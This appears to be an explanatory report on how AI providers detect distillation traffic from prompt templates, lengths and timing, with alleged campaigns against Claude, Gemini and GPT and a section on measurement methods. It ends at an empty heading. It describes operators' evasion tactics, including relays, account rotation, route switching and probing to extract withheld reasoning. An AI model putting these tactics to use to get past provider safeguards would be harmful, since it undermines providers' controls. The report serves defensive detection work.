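# Identifying distillation traffic from the structure of prompts

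## What is distillation traffic, and why might its prompts give it away?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to give a small, cheap model some of the skill of a large one. When the teacher is a commercial language model, they usually get its outputs through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. *Distillation traffic* means requests sent to collect the answers as training data. In *organic traffic*, the sender wants the answers for their own sake, whether a person typed the request or a program sent it. Providers, the companies that sell access to the models, want to tell the two apart, and one way to try is to examine the structure of the prompts, including their fixed wording, lengths, order and timing.

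*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The harvester starts with N prompts x₁ to x_N, each including any fixed wording around the question. The teacher T returns an answer to each, yᵢ = T(xᵢ). The harvester then fine-tunes a base model on the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), adjusting its weights so that yᵢ becomes a more likely response to xᵢ. This doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. A few thousand pairs can be enough to improve a weak student model. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports that a model with 360 million parameters gained 10.4 points on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, from 3,000 question-and-answer pairs.

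Distillers can use a teacher model for more than solving problems. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, also covers extracting the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, using the teacher to clean a training set, and using it to grade a student's attempts so the grades can guide further training. A request to solve a problem shares little wording with a request to grade somebody else's solution, so there is no single "distillation prompt" to search for.

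Some harvesters don't write their own prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes AI companies that forwarded their users' requests to Anthropic's model, Claude, and kept the answers for training. It also describes companies that bought saved conversations from resellers, in which case the buyer never appears in the provider's logs.

### Permitted and unauthorised distillation

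Much distillation is legitimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from an industry body, counts distillation as authorised if it happens within a single company or uses an open model whose licence permits it. Google sells distillation as a cloud service, though Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that distilling its Gemini models without permission breaks the terms of service.

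Between those extremes, whether distillation is allowed depends on the contract, and the contracts have exceptions. OpenAI's *Business Terms* barred customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products. Customers could still train models that mainly classify or organise data, if they kept those models in-house, and could fine-tune OpenAI's own models on the outputs. OpenAI's later *Services Agreement* keeps the ban on competing models "except for a Permitted Exception". Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, for schools, forbid training competing models unless Anthropic has expressly approved it.

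Suppose a retailer sends 20,000 customer complaints to a model and asks it to label each one by urgency. Under the *Business Terms*, the retailer could train an in-house sorting tool on those labels. If it used them to train a rival labelling service and sold that service, it would probably have broken the contract. If it pasted the labels into a spreadsheet and trained nothing, the requests would not be distillation traffic. The text of the requests would be identical in all three cases.

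Definitions of unauthorised distillation vary, too. Anthropic reserves "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns. CNAS limits "adversarial distillation" to unauthorised extraction for a foreign adversary or for companies under its jurisdiction. All of these definitions depend on permission, scale or the operator's identity. A detector that reads only prompts cannot directly observe permission or identity, and it can measure scale only if it can determine which accounts belong together.

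### What the provider can observe

A provider that serves its own model can log each prompt and answer, the account that sent the prompt, and the time. In the timing study, Khilar assumes four log entries per request: the key (the credential that identifies an account), when the request arrived, when the model finished generating, and when the last byte of the answer left the server. The provider also has the email address, payment method and billing address behind the account, and the network address the request came from.

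CNAS sorts these signs into prompt, identity, network and behavioural signals. Behavioural signals include request volume and templated patterns across many accounts. Not every company that handles a request sees all four kinds. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. If a routing service spreads one customer's requests over several model hosts, each host sees only some of them.

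The best reason to study prompts is that they still reach the model when requests pass through a relay, a service that forwards other people's requests through its own accounts. A relay can replace the customer's identity with purchased credentials and send the traffic through addresses all over the world, but it still has to deliver the prompt for the model to answer. In practice, investigators have also used other evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company tied campaigns to particular AI developers through network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, sometimes with help from other firms that had seen the same actors.

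Two related areas of research use some of the same terms. Rawat and colleagues examine a finished student model for signs of its teacher, without access to the teacher's request logs. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) studies an eavesdropper who cannot read the prompts and guesses their topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets.

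### The basic terms

An account might send 2,000 requests that each say "Solve the following problem, show every step, and put the final answer on the last line", followed by a different maths problem. The fixed sentence and the slot for the problem together form a *prompt template*.

A *fingerprint* is a set of measurements that tends to stay similar within one source and differ between sources. For this account, the fingerprint might be that 98% of prompts open with the same dozen words, the median prompt is 70 words long, and a new request starts about two seconds after each answer ends. If another account shows nearly the same figures, the same script may be sending the prompts for both. These fingerprints aren't unique, because two strangers who copied the same template from a tutorial could share much of one.

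An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, with texts of similar meaning placed close together. "My router won't restart" and "The wifi box is stuck" have no words in common but should get nearby embeddings, while "Which router cuts a cleaner groove in oak?" should be farther from both, even though it shares the word "router" with the first. A provider can use embeddings to check whether a set of requests keeps returning to similar meanings even when the wording changes.

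Detectors usually judge requests in batches. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) explain in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* that a single request often looks innocent because attackers draw on natural text, ordinary task inputs and textbook-like questions. Liu et al. therefore test a *traffic window*, a batch of requests from one account, several accounts or the whole service over a short interval. They model a contaminated window as a draw from (1 − ρ)P_b + ρP_a, where P_b is the distribution of benign requests, P_a is the distribution of the attacker's requests and ρ is the attacker's share. Their standard window holds 1,500 requests, so at ρ = 0.05 the detector has to detect the effect of about 75 attacker requests on the whole batch.

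Two rates describe how well this works. The *detection rate* is the share of real distillation windows (or accounts, or campaigns) that the detector flags, so flagging 45 out of 50 gives a rate of 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of organic ones that it flags by mistake, so flagging 3 out of 1,000 gives a rate of 0.3%. Even a false-positive rate this low matters when harvesters are rare. If a provider has a million organic accounts and 1,000 harvesting ones, a detector with those per-account rates flags 900 harvesting accounts and 3,000 organic ones, so more than three quarters of its flags are wrong.

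### The argument from structure, and the reply

Someone distilling a model wants many examples of the skill they hope to copy, and the examples have to vary because repeating a question teaches the student model little. Writing 100,000 prompts by hand is impractical, so a script usually fills a template from a long list of problems. A uniform template also keeps the answers in a uniform format, ready for the next stage of training. The requests should therefore be repetitive in form and focused on the chosen skill, while covering a wide range of problems.

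Many ordinary customers also send requests like that. A translation app wraps every sentence in the same instruction, and a batch job asks one question about each of 50,000 invoices. A company deciding which model to buy runs thousands of varied problems on a single skill through one template, which meets all three expectations. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found that harmless groups working through a maths benchmark set off one detector about as often as distillation did, and concluded that the monitor "detects coordinated topic shift, not extraction". The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that every harvesting technique on its list, from asking for step-by-step reasoning to having a model grade answers, has benign uses.

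So structure is evidence of distillation only if it is unusual in degree or appears in an unusual place. Anthropic argues roughly this. Any consultancy might send its example prompt, which opens "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge". Anthropic becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts that seem to be working together send tens of thousands of versions of that prompt, all to get at one narrow skill. The wording of one prompt cannot show the volume or the links between accounts.

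Google Threat Intelligence Group found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in the user's language. It took the breadth of the questions to suggest an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, whereas the other report treated narrowness as suspicious. The two readings are compatible, because someone collecting outputs can ask about many subjects while requesting the same kind of behaviour in all of them. But they leave analysts a lot of room for interpretation. Unless someone defines "broad" and "narrow" in advance and measures ordinary customers by the same standard, most heavy scripted use will fit one description or the other.

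### Automated, coordinated, or meant for training

A suspicious pattern can mean that software is sending the requests, that one operator is running several accounts, or that someone intends to train a model on the answers. These are separate claims, and most combinations of them occur in practice.

| Case | Automated? | Coordinated? | Meant for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retailer's nightly job that labels complaints for its staff | Yes | No | No |
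| Students typing in the same homework question | No | No, though the prompts look alike | No |
| A company spreading one queue of product work over ten of its own keys | Yes | Yes | No |
| A researcher collecting 300 answers by hand to fine-tune a model | No | No | Yes |
| A relay that forwards real users' requests and keeps the answers to sell as training data | Yes | Yes | By the relay, not by the users |
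| A scripted campaign over thousands of accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Automation is the easiest of the three to establish. One account's log is often enough, if it shows a long template shared across prompts or a new request two seconds after every answer through the night. Automation is also the least incriminating, since APIs are meant to be used by software. Consumer chat services are an exception, because OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid extracting output automatically, regardless of purpose.

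Detecting coordination requires comparing accounts, and unrelated users can look coordinated too. The students in the table look similar because they share a deadline, though they have no common operator. This report calls such similarity among unrelated users *benign coordination*. Even when one operator controls the accounts, that operator may be a legitimate business. Khilar included such a business in the timing experiments, with four workers sharing ten keys, because it "looks exactly like a campaign", and concludes that timing shows that accounts share machinery but not why they share it.

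Purpose is the hardest to establish, because training happens after the answers have left the provider's servers. The nearest thing to direct evidence in the prompts is large-scale, repeated attempts to extract reasoning that the provider deliberately withholds. Where the prompts resemble ordinary work, Khilar gives an upper limit on how often any test of them can catch a campaign. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks some innocent group sends requests with exactly the same statistical distribution as the campaign's. A test that raises false alarms in at most a fraction α of campaign-free weeks can then catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. If the tolerated false-alarm rate is 1% and such a group appears in one week out of ten, the limit is 10%, and neither more computing power nor a better embedding can raise it. Evidence from outside the prompts can. In one case, Anthropic checked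 the timing of a campaign against the suspected company's public product roadmap.

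## What have providers and governments seen in real campaigns?

The most detailed public accounts of distillation campaigns come from Anthropic, which has also made many of the accusations. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI companies had collected over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

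Each company allegedly concentrated on a few skills. MiniMax sought coding by agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Moonshot also sought agent skills, as well as data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek's much smaller collection included reasoning problems, requests to grade answers against a rubric, and requests for censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions. These three kinds of request probably shared little wording.

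Anthropic lists three hallmarks of a distillation attack: massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training. A provider can measure volume and repetition. Requests for valuable content, such as coding and tool use, are weaker evidence because many paying customers make them too. Anthropic called the traffic "distinct from normal usage patterns" but published no figures for normal usage, so outsiders can't tell how distinct it was.

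The accounts also behaved differently in each campaign. DeepSeek's accounts showed identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods, which Anthropic took as a sign that one operator was spreading a workload across them. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types over several access routes, and Anthropic says this variety made the operation harder to recognise as one campaign. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Many ordinary developers also try a new model on its first day, so the switch is useful evidence only if something else already links the accounts.

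### How an ordinary prompt became suspicious

Anthropic's "expert data analyst" prompt approximates the prompts the company saw and isn't copied from a log. After the opening, it includes instructions to provide "data-driven insights — not summaries or visualizations" and complete, transparent reasoning. A consultant might want that, but so might someone building a training set, since prose with the reasoning spelled out is more useful for training a language model than a chart.

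The number of similar requests raises suspicion. If the tens of thousands of variations Anthropic describes were 30,000 requests spread evenly over 300 accounts, each account would send 100 requests for data analysis, which is unremarkable for a small firm. An analyst would have to pool the accounts to see 30,000 requests built on the same frame and aimed at the same skill.

Unrelated users can share a prompt template, though, so the provider needs evidence beyond the wording to group the accounts, such as the payment methods and timing in the DeepSeek case.

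### One fixed prompt, nearly 3 million times a day

In September 2026 Anthropic published further accusations against seven Chinese labs. It called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Alibaba's software allegedly added one fixed prompt to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the final answer. The tasks varied but focused on software engineering and long, multi-step work. This is the clearest published example of a template with a changing slot. Alibaba then allegedly converted the transcripts into training data for its Qwen models.

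At its peak the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 860 per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. (The 3,500 accounts go with the peak and not with the 151 million. Alibaba had also used an earlier pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and shifted its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first.)

A single account sending 860 requests a day gives a detector a lot of data. It would take less than two days to fill the 1,500-request window that Liu and colleagues used, and every request would contain the fixed prompt. The volume alone is weak evidence, since a busy customer-service app can send far more. The repeated wording is more informative and can also help link accounts, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it found the accounts that way.

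Anthropic found that some of the accounts linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies were buying access from the same proxy services. Linking an account to Alibaba therefore doesn't show who sent each request through it.

These figures differ a lot from the ones Anthropic gave in June. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a news report on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext. Anthropic named software engineering and agentic reasoning as the targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. These match the targets in the September report.

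The exchange counts are compatible. The two periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding the totals would count some exchanges twice. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If that rate was steady, about 23 million of the 151 million exchanges fell in the overlap, leaving about 128 million for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July. That is about 2.3 million a day, which is consistent with a peak of nearly 3 million. On this assumption, daily traffic more than tripled after the period covered by the letter.

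The account counts are harder to reconcile. Most likely, the June figure included every account that took part, many of them short-lived, while the September report described only the two main pools. Anthropic may also have revised which accounts it attributed to Alibaba. It hasn't explained the difference, so the number of accounts behind the 151 million exchanges remains uncertain.

### Six requests a day from real users

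In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of sending very different traffic. Moonshot allegedly forwarded requests from users of its own model, Kimi, to Claude and showed them Claude's answers without telling them. Over one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. That is about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, so one account would need about nine months to fill a 1,500-request window.

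These prompts are hard to detect partly because of the low rate and partly because real people wrote them for their own purposes. One was an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company, and another wanted an analysis of surveillance data. A provider looking for a harvester's template in the forwarded questions might find none. An odd mixture within one account could still stand out, such as a handful of requests about unrelated businesses in different languages. There are also clues outside the text, such as the accounts' apparent locations, which were mostly Singapore or Japan.

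It isn't clear how much of this relay traffic was distillation. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges and built software to extract training data from them. The rest may have served only to give Kimi's customers better answers. The relay episode was a small part of the over 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot between May and July, so six requests a day may not be typical of the company's other traffic.

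DeepSeek allegedly ran a more selective relay, picking out users of coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode and sending some of their requests to Claude. Anthropic attributes over 12.1 million exchanges during 14 days in July to DeepSeek. Coding tools usually add their own fixed instructions to a request, so much of the forwarded traffic would have shared a template with ordinary developers' requests.

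Xiaomi allegedly saved its users' conversations and later replayed them through Claude. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests over 20 days from more than 1,500 accounts, or about 13 per account per day. Most of the requests started arriving just as a free trial of Xiaomi's own model was ending, and Anthropic suspects Xiaomi offered the trial to collect prompts.

Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, allegedly rotated through 273 accounts in ten days. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through a program for cleaning up harvested reasoning during a ten-day period in June. If the periods and accounts are the same, each account averaged about 280 requests per day. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same period and says that most of them cleaned distilled outputs. Most of the prompts therefore contained text that a model had already written,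 so a count of exchanges can greatly overstate the number of new training examples.

The structure of a campaign can also change over time. Anthropic describes an unnamed lab that sent over twelve thousand test requests, each trying a different way to obtain Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the lab then built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. A detector that looked only for repeated wording could easily miss the test requests but catch the larger campaign.

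### The campaigns against Google and OpenAI

Google reported a much smaller campaign against Gemini, of about 100,000 requests. At its alleged peak rate, Alibaba would have sent that many in about 50 minutes. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The campaign stood out because it sought Gemini's full reasoning.

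The same was true of the campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026. The operators were after protected reasoning, the internal working that OpenAI leaves out of its models' answers. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), an article on the security news site CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI traced the first low-level activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

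OpenAI found these users at four prompts per user over two days, an even lower rate than in the Moonshot relay. A handful of requests can identify an account when the form of the prompt is rare. Few ordinary customers have any reason to send prompts like these, whereas Kimi's users were asking ordinary questions, which probably explains the difference.

Shared prompt structure is less useful for showing that one operator controls all the accounts. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so more than one group had worked out the method. Separate groups using it would send similar prompts. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, and it tied only a "core cluster" to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot.

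The rates in the table are averages that treat every account as active for the whole period. An account that lasted only a few days would have been busier on those days than the average in its row.

| Alleged campaign | Period | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | One day, May–July 2026 | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 | Anthropic |
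| Alibaba, June letter | 22 April–5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 | Euronext |
| Zhipu, cleaning program | 10 days in June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 | Anthropic |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot relay | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's July case | 24–25 July 2026 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | Johnson |

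### The US government's account

That September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by late 2024. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

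The agencies say little about how the prompts were built. They focus on how operators gained access through direct APIs, cloud platforms, routing services that hide the customer's details, and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers. They also report that some operators switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them, so one provider might see a campaign stop just as another sees it start.

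Their list of what DeepSeek extracted is fairly broad, including legal work, creative and occupational writing, coaching, question answering and agent functions. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of traffic concentrated in a few areas, unless DeepSeek ran many narrow collections one after another.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates for the campaign are wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model with a permissive licence, so distilling it requires no false account and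 may well be authorised.

The advisory also differs from Anthropic's report. The agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. Anthropic mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, but the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, which it says Zhipu gave up. The two accounts could both be true, but these problems are a reason to use the advisory as evidence of what the US government believes and to be cautious about its details.

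### Attribution and the replies

Outsiders can't check most of this because the providers and agencies published totals, descriptions and conclusions, but not the request logs or the rules they used to group accounts.

Anthropic has described some of the evidence for its accusations. In February it said that it had used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of senior staff. If that is accurate, it is much better evidence of who was responsible than any similarity between prompts. The September report also alleges that SenseTime, another accused lab, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Requests like those would show what the harvested answers were for, which the harvesting prompts themselves don't.

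OpenAI has offered less evidence. Johnson notes that it cited no technical evidence for linking the July activity to Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons". That may be a fair reason, since publishing the evidence could help the next operator avoid detection, but readers have only OpenAI's word for the attribution.

Anthropic had accused, or was about to accuse, five of the six companies in the government's advisory. Some of this agreement may come from several organisations reading the same evidence rather than from independent confirmation, because Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other labs and with the authorities.

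Anthropic also has a policy reason to publicise its most alarming cases, which makes them a poor guide to what a typical campaign looks like, though it doesn't make the request counts wrong. In February, the company argued that distillation attacks strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic wants government help against Alibaba and other Chinese firms, and that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation.

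The public replies have mostly avoided the specifics. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report for the state-run Global Times that China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use around the world. After Anthropic's September report, the Foreign Ministry objected to what it called distortion and smears against China, according to Now財經's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. In June, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng as an expert who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a company that Anthropic added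 to its accusations three months later.

The charge of a double standard has some support. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes Elon Musk's testimony in a California court. Asked whether xAI had used distillation on OpenAI's models to train Grok, Musk called it a general practice among AI companies and then answered "Partly". His testimony makes it harder to treat distillation as misconduct in itself, but it doesn't rebut the narrower allegations about false identities, stolen payment cards and customers' conversations forwarded without their knowledge. The accused companies could help their case most on those allegations by addressing the accounts and the traffic directly.

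## How are templates, lengths and order turned into measurements?

Anthropic called the traffic in its February cases highly repetitive but gave no figure. To measure repetition, a provider must first decide which words of a prompt belong to the template and when two prompts count as the same. Those decisions can change the figure by more than the difference between a harvester and an ordinary customer.

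Measurements of this kind are older than language models. *A Large-scale Study of Automated Web Search Traffic* (2008), by Microsoft researchers Buehrer, Stokes and Chellapilla, examined programs that query search engines, for example to monitor a website's rank. According to *TrackMeNot* (2011), a paper on hiding real web searches among decoys, most of the researchers' features measured how much a user's searches varied in properties such as the length or number of keywords, and they treated obvious departures from the norm as suspicious.

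### Separating the template from its slots

Sometimes the customer has already separated the template from the rest of the prompt. Chat APIs usually let developers put standing instructions in their own field, the system prompt, which the provider can read directly. If the template is inside the message, the provider has to infer it from examples.

Engineers have the same problem with system logs. A program writes "Send file file_01" and "Send file file_02", and an analyst wants to recover "Send file *". He, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *A Directed Acyclic Graph Approach to Online Log Parsing*, describe a tool called Drain that does this as messages arrive. Suppose an account sends "Explain photosynthesis to a beginner" and then "Explain inflation to a beginner". Drain would handle them as follows:

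1. It masks values that its users have written rules for, such as IP addresses. For prompts, dates and web links would be natural choices.
2. It counts the words and compares only messages of equal length. Both prompts have five.
3. It groups messages by their first word, or by their last word if the first looks more like a variable (because it contains digits, for example). Both prompts go under "Explain".
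4. It calculates what share of the template's fixed words match, position by position. The first prompt serves as the initial template, and the second matches four of its five words. That gives 0.8, which is above the starting threshold of 0.5.
5. It replaces the word that differs with a wildcard, leaving "Explain * to a beginner".

The threshold rises as Drain finds more wildcards. Here it rises immediately to 1, so all four remaining fixed words must match, and "Explain gravity to a child" would start a new template.

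He and colleagues tested Drain on 11 sets of system logs, where its accuracy was between 0.92 and 1.00 and it beat five other parsers. Prompts are harder to parse because the text in a slot can vary in length. "Explain plate tectonics to a beginner" has six words, so step 2 separates it from the other two prompts. Drain has an optional step that merges templates if they share enough words in the same order, but the template for this prompt and the template for the other two would score only 0.8, below the 0.95 threshold that He and colleagues used. They needed the merging step for only one of their 11 log sets, but a provider would almost always need it for a template whose slot holds maths problems of 20 to 200 words.

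*SCOPE* (2026) extends Drain by matching from both ends of a message, which helps when a template starts with a variable, as in prompts that put the problem first and the instructions last. But *SCOPE* also builds on the observation that log messages contain far more fixed words than variable ones, whereas a prompt with a one-line instruction above a page of text contains far more variable words.

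Even with a perfect parser, someone has to choose how general the templates should be. *KELP* (2026) gives the example of two log lines that differ only in whether a service is "internal" or "external". A strict parser puts them in separate templates, while a more general one groups them together. Prompts require the same choice, since "Solve this algebra problem" and "Solve this geometry problem" could count as one template or two.

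A language model can also separate templates from the text that fills them. In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) used one to extract 2,163 distinct templates from 4,210 prompts in open-source applications. They also used it to label the parts of each prompt, such as the role, the task and the output format. In a hand-checked sample, it labelled every part correctly for 66% of prompts. That accuracy may be good enough for a survey, but running a large model over every customer request would be expensive.

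### Finding near-duplicates

A provider can skip templates and measure how much text two prompts share. Comparing every pair is too slow, since a million prompts make about 500 billion pairs. Hashing methods replace each prompt with a short code, so that similar prompts tend to get similar codes.

MinHash, which Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find duplicate web pages, starts by cutting each text into overlapping runs of, say, three words. If A and B are the sets of runs from two prompts, their similarity is

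J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

"Solve the following problem and show every step" contains six three-word runs. Replacing "show" with "explain" changes three of them, so the two prompts share 3 of 9 distinct runs and J is 0.33. MinHash gives every run a pseudo-random number and keeps only the smallest from each prompt. Every run in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the chance that the two prompts keep the same one is exactly J. With 200 different numberings, the two prompts should keep the same number in about 67. The provider can file prompts by small groups of these numbers and compare only prompts that share a group.

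SimHash represents each prompt as a single string of bits, often 64. It first turns each word into a bit string of the same length. At each position, it adds one for every word with a 1 there and subtracts one for every word with a 0, then keeps only the sign of the total as the prompt's bit. If θ is the angle between two prompts' word-count vectors, each bit differs with a probability of about θ/π. At an angle of 30 degrees, roughly 11 of 64 bits would differ.

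Both methods use the whole text, which can give misleading results. Suppose a harvester puts the same 40-word instruction in front of a different 60-word problem each time. Two such prompts share 38 of their 98 runs, so J is only 0.24. A customer-service app with a 90-word system prompt and 10-word questions gets 0.81, so it looks far more repetitive than the harvester. Hashing only the first 40 words would fix this example but wouldn't help when the instructions come last.

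Liu and colleagues compare embeddings of prompts. They consider direct comparison of raw prompts brittle, because extraction prompts can look just like benign ones on the surface.

### Template entropy

Once every prompt has a template label, entropy summarises how concentrated the account's templates are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of prompts that use template i. The unit is bits. An account that always uses one template scores 0.

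If 90 of an account's 100 prompts share one template and the other 10 each have a unique template, the entropy H is about 0.80 bits. The shared template contributes 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.14 bits. Each unique template contributes 0.01 × log₂(100), or about 0.066 bits, so the ten together add 0.66. If all 100 prompts had different templates, H would be log₂(100), or about 6.64 bits. A more intuitive measure is 2^H, the number of equally common templates that would give the same entropy, which is about 1.7 for the first account and 100 for the second.

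The score depends on how many prompts are measured. With 1,000 prompts in the same proportions (900 sharing a template and 100 unique), H rises to 1.13 bits. An account with only ten prompts can't score above 3.32 bits, however varied they are. A provider therefore has to compare samples of equal size.

Parsing errors can distort H more. Suppose the 90 templated prompts have slots of 30 different lengths, with three prompts of each length, and a parser like Drain treats each length as a separate template. H rises from 0.80 to about 5.2 bits, making a very repetitive account look close to fully varied.

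Even with a perfect parser, an ordinary product can score the same as a harvester. A customer-service bot puts one system prompt in front of every customer's question. If an account sends 90 requests from the bot and 10 one-off tests by its developers, it scores 0.80 bits, the same as the harvester. Without the tests it scores 0. Such templates are normal in products. Mao and colleagues collected theirs from products such as Microsoft's data-analysis agents and Uber's code-refactoring tool. The most common parts include a task, an output format and constraints, which are also the parts of a harvester's "solve this, show every step, put the answer on the last line."

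### Does variety inside the slots help?

Customers tend to ask the same few things, while a harvester has a reason to avoid repeats. The entropy of the text that remains after removing the template therefore seems like a natural measure.

If half of the bot's 90 customers ask about late deliveries, 30% about returns and 20% about passwords, their questions have an entropy of about 1.5 bits when grouped by subject. The harvester's 90 maths problems are all different and score 6.5 bits when each is counted separately. These scores aren't comparable because they use different standards. Grouped by subject, the harvester's problems may all count as algebra and score 0. If any difference in wording counts, the customers' messages may score nearly 6.5 too, because people include names and order numbers and phrase things in their own way. Slot variety can separate the bot's traffic from the harvester's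 only at some intermediate level of similarity, which the provider has to find by testing real traffic.

Khilar tried something similar with groups of accounts, scoring each group by comparing how tightly its prompts clustered at a coarse scale and at a fine one. In the development tests, the detector caught coordinated accounts sending human-written maths questions in 94% of cases, compared with 79% for MetaMathQA, a set of generated ones. This contradicted Khilar's expectation that generated training data would stay on one topic without forming tight clumps of near-duplicates, while ordinary groups would be clumpier. Having many accounts on one topic seems to have mattered more than the lack of near-duplicates.

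Other kinds of automated traffic can also have varied slots. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, ran a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected language-model server, for 84 days between June and September 2026. It sent prepared or rule-based replies and had no model behind it. Nearly 80% of the requests were only for information about the server's models or software version, but about 56,000 were requests to run a model. The table shows the seven largest groups of prompts sent to the honeypot's main text-generation address.

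| What the prompt asked for | Requests | Distinct prompts | Share distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 31,639 | 2,674 | 8.5% |
| Miscellaneous strings, such as "ping" | 6,977 | 18 | 0.3% |
| Repeating a word or number | 5,592 | 35 | 0.6% |
| Details of the model or system | 3,753 | 50 | 1.3% |
| General knowledge or creative writing | 1,924 | 33 | 1.7% |
| Reversing a string of letters | 1,536 | 1,531 | 99.7% |
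| Greetings | 1,247 | 21 | 1.7% |

Elzer and colleagues think the simple prompts were mostly probes to confirm that the server worked or to identify the model. In most groups, the same few strings arrived hundreds of times, which no harvester would want. The string-reversal prompts, however, appear to share one template with a fresh random string in nearly every request, so they have almost no template entropy and almost the maximum slot variety. The harvester in the invented example has the same profile, but hardly anyone would train a model on 1,531 reversed strings of nonsense. A program that used only these two measures couldn't rule out harvesting, though a person could after reading five of the prompts.

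### Prompt lengths

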